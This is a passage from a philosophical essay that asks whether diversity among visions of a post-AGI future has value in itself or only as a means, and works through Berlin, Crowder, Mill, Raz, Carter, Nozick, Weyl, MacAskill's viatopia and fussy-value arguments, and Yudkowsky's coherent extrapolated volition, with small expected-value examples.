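Williams's reasoning extends to visions if hoping for a good thing is a fitting response to it, as Moore thought enjoying a beautiful object was. If nobody hoped for a contemplative life any more, a real good would no longer have any admirers. Having many visions would then have final value, though that value would depend on the goods the visions are about. Extra visions would not always add to it, since a tenth vision of cured diseases adds nothing that the other nine lack, and a vision of tyranny adds nothing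 at all. If Berlin is right that people can understand goods they do not pursue, people who all hoped for the same future could also still appreciate the goods they did not hope for.

Berlin came closest to condemning a single shared vision when he described a society in which everyone accepts the same goals. All its problems would concern means, and technology could solve them. He thought people there would no longer use their moral, spiritual and aesthetic imagination. This worry fits poorly with his view that values also clash within a single person, though it sounds apt for a world run by capable machines. People who agreed that justice, mercy and liberty all matter would still have to decide how much of each to sacrifice in each new case, and they would have plenty to argue about. They would have no use for their imagination only if they also agreed on every trade-off.

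### Crowder's objection and the reply

The political theorist George Crowder attacked a closely related inference in *Pluralism and Liberalism* (1994). He argued that the plurality of values by itself gives us no reason to prefer liberal institutions or any other political arrangement. He thought liberals might do better to appeal to the limits that an existing political culture places on its members' moral commitments.

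In a reply with the same title, Berlin and Williams (1994) describe the pattern Crowder found in his opponents' arguments, which claim that pluralism supports some value and that this value supports liberalism. Crowder considered six candidates for the linking value, including diversity, and denied that pluralism supports diversity.

Berlin and Williams suspected Crowder of confusing the claim that justice need not prevail over loyalty in every conflict with the claim that there can be no good reason to put justice first in a particular one. Pluralists are committed only to the first claim, and can accept that reasonable people may come to agree about a particular conflict. Crowder had also objected, several times, that each candidate is only one value among others on the pluralist's own account. Berlin and Williams could not see why this was a problem, since someone can insist that variety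 is important and still accept that other things matter. The objection applies only if pluralists claim that variety overrides everything else.

The reply shows that a pluralist can consistently value diversity, but not that a pluralist must. Someone could list many basic goods, such as justice, mercy, friendship and knowledge, and leave out diversity without making a logical mistake.

Crowder later came closer to his critics' view. In *Value Pluralism and Communitarianism* he argued that pluralism points to personal autonomy, and in *The Problem of Value Pluralism* he derived norms of value diversity, autonomy and inclusive democracy from it. But Richard Arneson's *Value pluralism does not support liberalism* rejects the political theorist William Galston's argument that people should be free to live as they choose because the many goods are incommensurable (they have no common measure).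 Even Crowder, in *Value Pluralism, Diversity and Liberalism* (2015), observed that Berlin never made clear what connects pluralism with liberalism.

An example shows why incommensurability is not enough. Suppose an official orders a woman to become a teacher when she would have chosen surgery, and neither career is better for her than the other. She can complain that the official made a choice that was hers to make, but not that she ended up with the worse career. Her complaint is about liberty, and it would be just as strong if there were only one basic good.

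### What variety does for a free person

In the third chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill called individuality one of the elements of well-being. He thought that people exercise perception, judgement and even moral preference only when they make choices. In his view, someone who lets the world choose his plan of life needs only an ape's ability to imitate. Mill also imagined automatons in human form that could build houses, grow corn, try court cases and say prayers. He thought it would be a considerable loss to exchange men and women for them, because it matters what sort of people do these things as well as what they get done.

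Mill treated individuality as a component of well-being, and variety as partly its result and partly one of its conditions. People differ as plants do, he argued, so those who develop in their own way will turn out differently. They also need varied surroundings to develop at all, a point he took from Wilhelm von Humboldt. Mill also thought variety useful because it helps people find the truth. He complained that the English of his day read the same things, went to the same places and had "their hopes and fears directed to the same objects". The remark about hopes and fears is a complaint about uniform visions. Mill objected because people had stopped forming hopes of their own, so his complaint would not apply to people who had each thought hard and reached the same hope.

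In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argues that an autonomous person is part author of her own life, which requires certain mental abilities, independence from coercion and manipulation, and an adequate range of options. He illustrates the last condition with a man trapped in a pit who has enough food to survive but can decide only such things as whether to eat now or later and whether to scratch his left ear. The man is not autonomous, despite having many choices, because they are all trivial. The options must also differ. Hundreds of identical houses give a buyer less choice than a flat in town and a house in the suburbs. Several of the options must be good as well, because a choice between one decent life and several wicked ones is not enough for autonomy.

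Raz treats a plurality of worthwhile options as a component of autonomy. The options he means are ways of life, and he requires only an adequate range of them. Once people have enough good options, one more does not make them more autonomous in his sense. Visions of the future matter too, but less directly, since a person cannot choose a way of life that she has never conceived of. Many ways of life also exist only because other people keep up the practices they depend on, as a monk's life depends on a monastery.

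In *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), Ian Carter argues that freedom is valuable not only because particular things are worth doing. He thinks it also has what he calls non-specific value, so that having more of it is good whatever the options are. Suppose a government bans a hobby that nobody has ever wanted to take up. Carter thinks people have lost something, though they would have lost nothing if freedom had only specific value. One of his reasons is that people don't know what they will want later, so it makes sense for them to value freedom without knowing what they will use it for.

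On Carter's view, having many open options is part of being free, and freedom may be valuable as an end. That is a strong reason not to close off possible futures, even ones that nobody finds attractive today, but it gives little support to having diverse imagined futures. Carter counts people as free when nobody prevents them from acting, so a population that never imagines living differently could be as free as one that constantly does.

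Robert Nozick opened the last chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) with a thought experiment in which anyone can imagine a world into existence, and all its inhabitants can leave for worlds they imagine themselves. The worlds that last are those that nobody wants to leave for another lasting one. The closest thing in real life is a framework in which people may found, join and leave communities but may not impose one on anyone else. Each community can be as strict as its members will accept. To argue that one community would not suit everyone, Nozick lists Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Yogi Berra, Picasso, Gandhi, Emma Goldman, the Buddha and many others, and asks whether any one kind of life would be best for all of them.

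Variety is a by-product in Nozick's framework. He expected a lot of it because people differ, goods conflict, and nobody knows enough about human beings to design the best society in advance, but the framework doesn't require it. Nozick distinguished imperialistic utopians, who would force everybody into one kind of community, from missionary utopians, who hope to persuade everybody to join one. His framework rules out force but allows persuasion, even if everybody ends up in the same kind of community.

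### If everyone freely agreed

Suppose the missionaries do succeed. Everyone on Earth comes to hope for the same future, say a world of small towns where machines do the dull work and people govern themselves. Nobody forced or tricked them. They know the alternatives, which remain open, and any of them could change their mind tomorrow.

Liberal pluralists would accept this agreement, since they oppose domination, not uniformity as such. According to *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, they would object if competitive pressure, or ideas that spread well enough to drive out all others, had in effect coerced people into agreeing. The essay also allows that liberal pluralism could treat permanent pluralism as an end. That is compatible with accepting free agreement if permanent pluralism means a lasting framework that permits differences, whether or not people continue to differ.

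The four writers on liberty would look for different faults in the agreement.

| Writer | When agreement on one vision would be a loss |
|---|---|
| Mill | People took the vision from others without thinking it through, or can no longer imagine anything else |
| Raz | Too few worthwhile ways of life are left to choose from |
| Carter | People can do less than they could before |
| Nozick | Somebody cannot leave, or cannot found a different kind of community |

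The world of small towns, as described, has none of these faults, so none of the four has clear grounds for regret. A reader may still feel that something is missing, either because diversity among visions is valuable in itself or because the reader does not really believe the agreement was free. That doubt would be understandable, since no large population has ever agreed on anything so contentious without considerable pressure.

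The case is harder for the children, who grow up among people who all hope for the same thing, whereas their parents compared many visions before settling on one. Mill ended his chapter by warning that people soon become unable to conceive of diversity once they are no longer used to seeing it. Raz would add that a way of life can stop being an option when nobody keeps up its practices. An agreement that was free in one generation may therefore leave the next less free, even if nobody intends it. This is a reason to preserve alternatives even if diversity is not valuable in itself. Preserving them would take good schools, full libraries and perhaps a few towns with unusual ways of life, but it would not require anyone to hope for a future they did not want.

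### Plural values in writing about AI

Tasioulas uses value pluralism to argue against what he considers the prevailing outlook among AI scientists, that the right action is whatever best satisfies people's preferences. His example of this outlook is Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*. If goods are plural and incommensurable, there may be no optimum for a machine to find, and some apparent error in human judgement may be harmless. For example, researchers who treat differences between judges' bail decisions as noise tend to assume that each case has one correct answer, when several may be reasonable. Several visions of a future with advanced AI could likewise be reasonable, so a planner who averaged everyone's hopes to cancel out noise might discard good ones.

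Tasioulas also thinks people should make some decisions themselves, even when a machine could. When several options are reasonable, people express and develop their tastes and characters by choosing among them. He thinks living well consists in taking part in worthwhile activities, not in passively receiving satisfaction, as people would if a government put a happiness drug in the water supply. If he is right, something would be wrong with a future that an AI system had worked out from people's preferences and delivered to them, even if they liked it. He values people's participation, which would probably produce many visions of the future, but he gives no reason to think it would be worth less if everyone ended up with the same one.

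The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in his essays on otherness and control that if every agent wants to arrange the whole universe in its own ideal way, a small difference in values is enough to make each agent's ideal nearly worthless to the others. This could happen even between two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of perfect happiness. Under liberalism, they can live together without wanting the same things, as long as they respect boundaries and deal fairly with each other. This explains why differences need not be dangerous, but it does not imply that they are good.

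In *Why I Am a Pluralist* (2022), the economist Glen Weyl defines pluralism as a philosophy that "recognizes and fosters" the flourishing of diverse social groups and cooperation between them. Weyl thinks that common visions of AI lean towards a single all-embracing system, while common visions of blockchains and virtual worlds break society up into isolated individuals. He wants technology that serves the groups in between, which he considers important in their own right and not merely for how they serve their members' interests. He credits the political theorist Danielle Allen and Audrey Tang, later Taiwan's first digital minister, among others, with shaping his ideas, which he and Tang developed further in their book *Plurality* (2024).

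Two of his principles apply directly to visions of the future. The first is that a view deserves more credence when people from different groups accept it than when equally many people from one group do. The second is that the set of groups should keep changing, and that society should encourage new ones to form. He thinks of knowledge as ecologists think of life, as a growing number of coexisting forms, and he doubts that anyone could say what a single best language or religion would be. Someone who held these views would have reason to regret the world of small towns, because a society with one outlook has stopped producing new outlooks. But part of the regret would be about usefulness, because agreement across groups is informative only while the groups still differ.

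Weyl's history also supports Crowder's original objection. His examples of institutions that represent groups include a scheme that the statistician Corrado Gini designed for Mussolini, in which representatives of industries replaced the national parliament. Weyl rejects such schemes because the groups did not answer to their members. He has to add democracy and liberty to pluralism in order to rule them out.

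### Who guards the exits

Nozick's framework and the liberal pluralist futures both depend on a right to leave. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* notes that someone has to enforce this right. A community's promise to let people leave may mean very little if it has superintelligent machines and its neighbours do not. Some authority has to be strong enough to override any community, and nobody can be free to leave that authority's jurisdiction. States play this role today, and Nozick's framework also has a central authority. Nozick also saw that children pose a special problem, since a child who never hears about other communities cannot decide to join one.

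The authority would have to decide when it is protecting people and when it is imposing its own values on them. Governments already struggle with this over religious schooling. The authority would also need wide support, so even a world of ten thousand communities would need nearly everyone to share one vision of the rules. Some visions don't fit inside such a framework. For example, some people would like to live in a world that has refused superhuman machines. The framework could give them a territory without these machines, but might have to use superhuman machines to guard it.

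Some technologies could reduce the need for a guard. Encryption, for example, lets people keep secrets from opponents with far more computing power. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has argued since 2023 for speeding up technologies that favour defence and decentralisation. Such technologies could make it harder for outsiders to dominate a community. They would do less for members who want to leave, and they might help the community's leaders hide what they do to members.

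Competition could reduce diversity even if everyone remained free to leave their community. Suppose that two communities begin equally rich. One invests everything it can, and its wealth grows by 3 per cent a year. The other spends more on festivals and long holidays, and its wealth grows by 2 per cent. After a century the festive community owns a little over a quarter of their combined wealth, and after five centuries less than 1 per cent. If AI raised the growth rates to 30 and 20 per cent, its share would fall below 1 per cent in about sixty years. This could happen without anyone breaking a rule, and the festive community may be happier than ever. There would still be two communities, so what Stirling calls variety would be unchanged, but balance would have nearly vanished. Ideas can compete in the same way, and a vision with rich backers may crowd out the rest.

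Preserving the balance would mean taking wealth from people who had acquired it fairly, or limiting what they could do with it. Nozick argued that free exchanges will soon disturb any chosen distribution of wealth, and that only constant interference can maintain it. His target was economic equality, but the argument also applies to an even spread of ways of life, since that is a pattern too. Raz would allow a milder remedy. He thought that governments may use public money to support worthwhile options, because people's autonomy depends on having them. That would justify keeping the festive community going without trying to restore the balance. Even this much support has no justification if diversity matters only as a by-product of liberty, and anyone who values diversity in itself has to decide how much liberty to give up for it.

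## The case that the value is only usefulness

An instrumentalist, someone who thinks diversity among visions is valuable only as a means to other goods, would find the festive community easier to judge. She would support it only if its benefits to people justified the resources it needed. Likewise, if everyone came to hope for the same future, she would regret it only if people made worse decisions, learned less or enjoyed life less as a result.

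Someone who values diversity only for its usefulness may still want a great many visions of the future. She can also say which ones are worth having and when to stop adding more, which is difficult for someone who relies on intuitions about cups and shoes.

### What many visions are good for

Some of diversity's uses come from people caring about different things. In *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, Schwitzgebel summarises a draft in which the philosophers Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen defend moral diversity on these grounds. If people care intensely about different causes, a society can seek a cure for cancer, help the homeless and protest against unjust government all at once. Most people who develop unusual moral views will be mistaken, but a few may be right, as the first abolitionists were. People also do better with priorities that suit their temperaments, since some thrive in battle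 and others in caregiving. Much of this applies to visions of the future. Someone who longs for a world of craft workshops, for example, will learn things about workshops that nobody else would bother to.

Imagining diverse futures also helps people prepare for what might happen. Avin reviews the ways people explore the future of AI and finds a weakness in each. Films favour robots, because a robot is easier to show than an algorithm or a network. Experts offer careful arguments but tend to predict badly. Surveys record what experts think but not why, and all the experts could be wrong in the same way. Governments that gather evidence tend to avoid the questions experts disagree on most, although these may need the most attention. In role-playing games, experts and other people can work through a future together, but the results depend heavily on who takes part.

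Because the tools fail in different ways, Avin suggests judging the collection of narratives as a whole and asking whether some dominate without good reason. Comparing narratives can also expose unnoticed assumptions. Someone who has seen only films about robots may assume that a dangerous machine has a body, so people could lock it in a room. A story about software running on thousands of computers at once would correct that assumption.

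*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more formal method for imagining catastrophes. It divides possible disasters into those people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those nobody has imagined. An agency writes a detailed story about one disaster, and insurance underwriters estimate how likely it is and how much damage it would do. The agency combines their estimates, publishes the result and writes another story. Each round moves a disaster from the unimagined group to the imagined one. A US federal programme already does something similar when it asks insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical terrorist attack.

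They start from a standard insurance model in which disasters of each kind strike at random but at a steady average rate. If disasters of kind *k* happen λₖ times a year and cause an average loss of ξₖ, the expected loss per year is

λ₁ξ₁ + λ₂ξ₂ + … + λₙξₙ.

Analysts who have never thought of one kind of disaster leave it out of their estimates, which amounts to setting its expected cost at zero. Suppose the kinds they know about cost an average of 5 billion dollars a year, and another kind would strike once in fifty years and cost 200 billion. The true average is 9 billion a year, but the analysts will report 5 billion until the disaster happens or someone imagines it. Carpenter and colleagues call the underlying mistake the Lucretius problem, Nassim Taleb's name for assuming that nothing can be worse than the worst thing that has happened so far.

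They recommend keeping the writers independent of the underwriters and working on several kinds of disaster in parallel. They also want each story to include an action that would have prevented the disaster, which forces the writers to commit to specific causal claims. The method may reassure people as well as alarm them, since underwriters can assign a low probability to a story that requires a long series of unlikely events.

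So far the method is a proposal with a mathematical model behind it. The model assumes that once people have imagined an event, they record it and never forget it. If so, a scenario can be useful even if nobody still believes in it or ever wanted it. A few people with no enthusiasm for any of the scenarios could write and file all that are needed. An AI system could probably do this too, as Carpenter and colleagues expect such systems to help. Avoiding surprise is therefore a good reason to have many scenarios, but a much weaker reason to have many people who hope for different things.

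The history of medicine provides a better reason. Doctors once disagreed about whether stomach acid or bacteria caused peptic ulcers. An influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria, and research on that hypothesis almost stopped. A few dissenters kept working on it, and in the 1980s they produced decisive evidence for it. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) uses the case to argue that teams of varied AI agents should make more discoveries than one superintelligent agent, partly because a varied team is slower to settle on a misleading answer. The bacterial hypothesis helped patients only because some people believed in it enough to run experiments.

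The comparison with visions is imperfect because people with rival visions often disagree about what would count as success, while doctors on both sides of the ulcer dispute wanted the patient to recover. Singer and Garzino Demo also rely on a theorem by the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which varied groups can outperform groups of experts on hard problems. But the problem solvers in the theorem also all agree on which solutions are better.

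More diversity is not always more useful. Avin warns that disagreement among experts can paralyse their audience, and that people who benefit from delay can exploit this. An instrumentalist would stop adding visions once another would confuse people more than it informed them.

### Waiting until we know more

People can be wrong about what is good as well as about what will happen. In *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) therefore argues that committing now to one vision of the future would be a great mistake. He thinks we should act as though we had almost no idea what the best achievable futures would look like, because he expects a great deal of moral progress and many discoveries about what is possible.

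MacAskill's alternative is "viatopia", a halfway stage from which society is well placed to reach one of the best futures, even though nobody yet knows what that future will be like. His essay *Viatopia* (2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, compares humanity to a teenager who doesn't know what to do with her life but knows that a good education will keep her options open. He contrasts this outlook with utopianism, which aims at an ideal end state, and with what Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering, which deals with the most urgent problems one by one. He thinks we cannot use the piecemeal approach to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to become wiser first.

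MacAskill describes a viatopia by adapting an idea from John Rawls, who listed things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. Similarly, a society might want wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe, whatever future its members favour. One version of viatopia is the "long reflection", which MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord promoted earlier. Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe, then spend as long as it needs debating what a flourishing society would be.

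In MacAskill's viatopia, many moral outlooks flourish and many futures remain possible, but he also wants public deliberation in which better arguments win over time. If that worked, some visions would lose supporters because people had found out what was wrong with them, and an instrumentalist would welcome this. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* explicitly bases the high expected value of keeping options open on our uncertainty about values. If we were confident about values, keeping options open would mean giving up something of value.

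The same essay raises several difficulties with a long reflection. To become safe enough for one, humanity might have to make large, irreversible decisions about global government, settling space and the use of AI, which are the decisions it was supposed to reflect on first. It is also unclear who would decide that the reflection was over. And if people are quickly losing their influence over the future, waiting may leave them with nothing to decide.

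### What an open option is worth

Suppose a society is considering three visions of its future: abundance under benevolent machines, self-governing communities, and a people who have given up some machines. Their chances of being the best are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Pursuing the best one is worth 100 points, and pursuing either of the others is worth 40. The society will eventually learn which is best, and keeping all three available until then subtracts 5 points. Committing now to the first vision has an expected value of 70 points, while waiting is worth 95. Waiting is better as long as it subtracts less than 30 points.

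| What the society does | Average result |
|---|---|
| Commits to abundance now | 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 70 |
| Keeps abundance and communities until it knows which vision is best | 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 40 = 88, before costs |
| Keeps all three until it knows which is best | 100 − 5 = 95 |

Even the least likely vision is worth keeping, because it adds 12 points, which is more than the points lost by keeping all three. A vision with probability *p* of being the best adds 60*p* points, because the best result is 60 points better than the alternative. A vision with a 1 per cent chance adds only 0.6 points, so an instrumentalist would drop it unless keeping it lost less than that.

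The society gains nothing by waiting if it never learns anything. Suppose it finds the answer in time with probability *q* and otherwise settles for abundance. Keeping all three is then worth 65 + 30*q* points on average, which is more than 70 only if *q* is greater than one in six. Someone who expects the long reflection to make no progress should therefore commit now, even if she is as unsure about values as MacAskill.

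A society that can't wait could hedge by devoting half its resources to abundance and half to communities. It would get 70 points if either was best and 40 if neither was, for an average of 64. This is 6 points worse than betting everything on abundance, but it reduces the chance of ending up with only 40 from one half to one fifth. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much the society minds a bad result. Hedging only reduces the risk and doesn't raise the average, as keeping options open can.

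Strictly, the calculation is about futures the society could still bring about. It also applies to visions of those futures, because nobody can choose a future that everyone has forgotten, and a vision with no supporters is unlikely to be considered fairly when the society chooses. Remembering a vision usually takes few resources. Keeping the future it describes possible may take far more, for example if land and skills must be preserved for people who want to live without certain machines.

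### If people knew which vision was best

Now suppose the society learns for certain that abundance is the best of the three. Committing to it is worth 100 points, and keeping the others available is worth 95. In this decision the other two visions are no longer useful, and keeping them wastes 5 points.

Someone who still wanted to keep the other visions would have to value them for something other than helping the society choose, but she might still not value diversity as an end. She may think that the other visions make good novels, or that arguing about the future makes people better at arguing about everything else. She may also believe that people have a right to hope for what they like, in which case she would object to suppressing the other visions but not to everyone choosing to give them up. If she would still sacrifice the 5 points, or even one of them, when none of these reasons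 applied, she values diversity itself and is not an instrumentalist.

An instrumentalist can answer that nobody is ever certain about such things. In a comment on Forethought's newsletter, one reader of MacAskill's essay proposed that society should aim for viatopia "all the way down" and never give a final answer to how to live. If society did that, the other visions would always have some use, and the situation in the test would never arise.

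But people's reactions to a situation can be informative even if it never arises. A woman who says she would keep her old car even if someone gave her a better one has told us something about why she keeps it. The test doesn't need certainty either. If the chance that abundance is best rises to 95 per cent, the other two visions together are worth 3 points, and keeping them still means giving up 5. An instrumentalist would have dropped them once the chance passed about 92 per cent. Anyone who would knowingly keep them at 95 per cent, with the other benefits set aside, must value them at 2 points or more for some other reason. The reader's proposal is therefore a difficulty for instrumentalists, because if society should keep its options open for ever, however small its doubts become and however much it must give up, the reason cannot be only that the options might be useful.

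The instrumentalist's other, more troublesome answer is that people who are told one vision is certainly the best may accept this for the sake of argument but still doubt it, because they know how many confident planners have been wrong. Their wish to keep the alternatives might then come from ordinary caution, which they cannot set aside on request.

In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft on population ethics, MacAskill considers a similar suspicion about variety among lives and experiences, rather than among visions. He grants that variety might matter only because it supports exploration and learning, in which case the intuition in its favour would be a misfire. In reply, he imagines a moment more wonderful than anything people have yet experienced, which never happens because the world uses the same resources to repeat another moment that is very slightly better. He feels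 this as a tremendous loss. A critic can call this feeling a misfire too, and another example of the same kind is unlikely to persuade either of them.

Asking people how much they would pay for the other visions at different levels of confidence might be more revealing. Suppose experts tell them that abundance has a 60 per cent chance of being the best, then 90 per cent, then 99 per cent. If the amount falls almost to nothing as the doubt shrinks, usefulness explains their attitude well. If it levels off well above zero, either they value the visions for another reason or they don't believe the last figure. Researchers could partly separate these explanations by asking people how likely they think it is that the experts are wrong.

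If people do ignore the stipulation, their intuitions are poor evidence that diversity has value of its own, but they are not evidence that it has none. A person could also accept the whole case for viatopia, including the argument for keeping options open, and still think that variety is good in itself, as MacAskill's draft shows for variety among lives. An instrumentalist therefore needs a separate reason to reject that view.

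### Where the two views part

For most decisions today, the dispute makes little difference. In the example, waiting is worth 25 points more than committing at once. Baum and Owe would give diversity at most a small weight of its own, and adding a point or two to that gain would not change the decision. The two views lead to different decisions mainly when visions have little or no use left, or when something useful adds hardly any diversity.

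Instrumentalists and people who value diversity in itself may disagree about visions that events have ruled out. A future in which nobody ever builds a machine that can hold a conversation was possible a few decades ago but no longer is. An instrumentalist would first check that it really was impossible, since doctors were once wrongly sure that bacteria did not cause stomach ulcers. She would then keep a record of the vision, in case people's reasons for wanting it applied to something still achievable, such as towns without talking machines. She would not care whether anyone still longed for it. Someone who values diversity in itself might be glad that a few people did, though she would have to weigh this against the unhappiness of hoping for something that cannot happen.

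Another case is a vision that nobody can act on, such as an elaborate future that an old man writes in a notebook no one else will ever read. If he had written down the same future as everybody else, and enjoyed it as much, an instrumentalist would see no loss, while a defender of final value would see a small one. The instrumentalist's verdict doesn't carry over to people whose visions have no effect only because no government or company consults them. Their visions might be very useful if someone did, so the instrumentalist has a good reason to start consulting them.

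Near-duplicates reverse the pattern, because the instrumentalist wants more of them than someone who values diversity in itself. Suppose only one group preserves the vision of a people who have given up some machines, and there is a 20 per cent chance that the group will break up, and its vision disappear, before the society makes its choice. A second group with the same vision and the same independent risk would reduce the chance of losing it to 4 per cent. Since the vision is worth 12 points, the second group is worth about 1.9. A group with an entirely new vision that had a 1 per cent chance of being the best would be worth 0.6 at most. A foundation that can fund only one of these groups should choose the duplicate if it cares only about usefulness, but the new vision if it also values diversity in itself enough to make up the difference of at least 1.3 points.

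## The case for converging on a shared vision

Someone might think that people have many visions of the future only because they have not yet found the right one, and that they should be glad when the number falls, just as medical researchers would rather have a cure that works than a permanent variety of treatments that fail. On this view, a foundation that pays to preserve several visions may be making a mistake, whichever ones it picks.

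### If few futures are close to the best

In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse compare reaching an excellent future to sailing to an uninhabited island. They argue that the island is small and far from port, which makes the voyage hard. They call a future a "eutopia" if it is at least 90 per cent as good as the best that humanity could realistically achieve, and "mostly great" if it is at least 50 per cent as good.

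They define these percentages through gambles. Extinction counts as 0 and the best achievable future as 1. A future is worth 0.5 if a guarantee of it is exactly as good as an even chance of the best future or extinction. If a delightful world is worth less than 0.5, we should therefore hope for the coin toss instead, which they admit is not intuitively obvious. Hoping for the gamble would not by itself entitle anyone to take it on everyone's behalf.

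A view of value is "easygoing" if a wide range of futures are close to the best by its standard, and "fussy" if only a narrow range are. The test is how likely a mostly great future would be if humanity survived but made no more effort than it does today to find and bring about the best outcomes. A view is fussy if it implies a chance below about 1 per cent.

Their test case is a world of a hundred billion happy people who are free, at peace and able to choose among many cultures, on an Earth where nature has recovered. Even this world could have a serious flaw. People might own digital minds as they now own software, and give those minds much worse lives than they could have had. They might instead give these minds the vote and soon lose control of society to them, which would be a disaster if human values matter in some special way. They might ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural.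 Avoiding one of these mistakes can mean making another, and the inhabitants might be content with the result. Most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or similar wrongs, and often even the victims did not see them as wrong.

Fussiness is also hard to avoid in theory. If value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, an ideal civilisation that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of what is possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Setting an upper limit on value doesn't solve the problem if the view adds up good and bad things separately and treats them symmetrically. One happy solar system might then be enough to get halfway to the limit for good things, but one solar system's worth of misery would also go halfway to the limit for bad things. A civilisation spread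 over 10²² stars would therefore fall short of "mostly great" if one part in 10²² went wrong. One type of view that is probably easygoing subtracts the bad from the good before applying a low limit. However, it has the strange result that a universe in which vast amounts of good and evil exactly cancel out becomes mostly great with the addition of one pleasant solar system.

If a fussy view is correct, most visions of the future, including many attractive ones, describe worlds that would waste most of the value that was possible. A collection of visions then seems less valuable, because most of them would be wrong about what to aim for.

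### Multiplying instead of adding

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that one flaw can greatly reduce a future's value because that value is the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, rather than their sum. A future that scores 0.8 on each of five factors has an average of 0.8 but a product of only about 0.33. In one of their examples, the six scores are 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average is 0.78, but the product is only 0.021, almost entirely because of the third score.

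In one toy model, a future's value is the product of five factors, each given a random score between 0 and 1, with every score equally likely. The average value of a future is then 1/2⁵, or about 0.03. A future at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48. If that counts as the best achievable future, only about 1.5 per cent of futures are at least half as good.

This result depends mainly on multiplying the five scores. If the value of a future were their average instead, a typical future would be worth 0.5 and the best would be less than twice as good. Multiplying makes sense for factors without which nothing else is worth having. Happiness may be such a factor, since a world without any might well be worthless, but each of the other factors needs its own defence.

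A low score can also mislead. In the *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, one of the authors cautions that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best need not be barren or hollow. It might be our own world with all the harm and pain removed. A vision of that world would be mistaken only in that something much better was possible.

If nearly all visions miss the target, the first one to win everybody over will probably miss it too, so people shouldn't necessarily hurry to agree. This is partly why MacAskill prefers viatopia to any particular end state. In *Convergence and Compromise*, the next essay in the series, he and Moorhouse also doubt that people will come to agree on what is best, even under good conditions. People with very different values agree today about health and wealth because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of both, a person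 who wants bliss and a person who wants achievement will want very different lives. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection to walking, where two people who start from the same place are still close together after ten metres in any direction but may be very far apart after a hundred miles.

A supporter of convergence can argue that diversity wastes resources. Suppose a hundred groups divide the available resources equally, and only one has a vision close to the best. If value grows in proportion to resources, and the other groups achieve almost nothing by comparison, the future will be worth about 1 per cent of what it could have been. Persuading the other ninety-nine groups to adopt that vision would make the future about a hundred times better. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that groups could trade and compromise instead, and that this is the most likely route to a mostly great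 future, though only under the right conditions. Trade works best when groups want different things, but the group with the best vision must still have something the others want.

### When diversity is one of the factors

The essay includes diversity in its list of factors and says that a world of happy and free clones could fall far short of the ideal. Three invented futures show how this changes the ranking.

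| Future | Score on each of four other factors | Diversity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good and varied | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.33 |
| Excellent clones | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Varied misery | 0.3 | 1 | 0.01 |

Diversity counts for far more here than Baum and Owe would allow, since the clones' world loses most of its value because they are alike. Diversity is also worth very little when everything else is going badly. Someone who finds the penalty too harsh can soften it by raising the diversity score to a small power. With a power of 0.05, a score of 0.1 multiplies the total by about 0.89, so uniformity reduces the value by about a tenth.

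These scores are for diversity within a future. If they measure how many ways of life a future contains, diversity is a reason for people to agree on which future they want. Everyone should want the good and varied world, and they are more likely to get it if more of them share that vision.

If a good future must also contain people who imagine different futures, complete agreement would destroy part of what people had agreed to pursue. If the scores for each factor were simply multiplied together, a zero for diversity among visions would make the whole world worthless, however happy, free and varied its people were. It is very hard to believe that a world becomes worthless because its inhabitants all hope for the same thing. If diversity among visions is a factor at all, it must therefore have a small weight, and a supporter of convergence can reasonably accept its loss in exchange for a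 better future.

### What people would agree on if they knew more

Agreement would be more reassuring if people reached it under better conditions than today's. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that a superintelligent machine should work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. It would then act where those wishes agree.

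In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would follow his instructions without helping him. In a harder example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect other people. His real motive is hatred, which he believes is never a good reason to kill. If he became more like the person he wants to be, he would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky would not count the murder as something Fred wants on reflection. Some visions of the future likewise rest on factual errors, and others on motives their supporters would reject on reflection.

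Yudkowsky wanted the machine to weigh how strong and clear people's wishes are, as well as how many people hold them. A strong and clear wish held by 10 per cent of humanity might offset a weak and confused preference held by 60 per cent. He also thought the machine should need less agreement to prevent something than to steer people towards one narrow future. If our distant descendants will probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we cannot understand, the machine should not fill our lives with cheesecake, but it might stop us from destroying the cheesecakes we have. Where people's wishes depend on choices they have not yet made, it should leave the options open.

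The proposal therefore requires less convergence than it first appears to. If people's considered wishes agreed only on avoiding catastrophe, the machine would prevent it and leave the rest to them. Yudkowsky later compared the remaining differences to pizza toppings, which a machine doesn't need to settle to save everyone from death.

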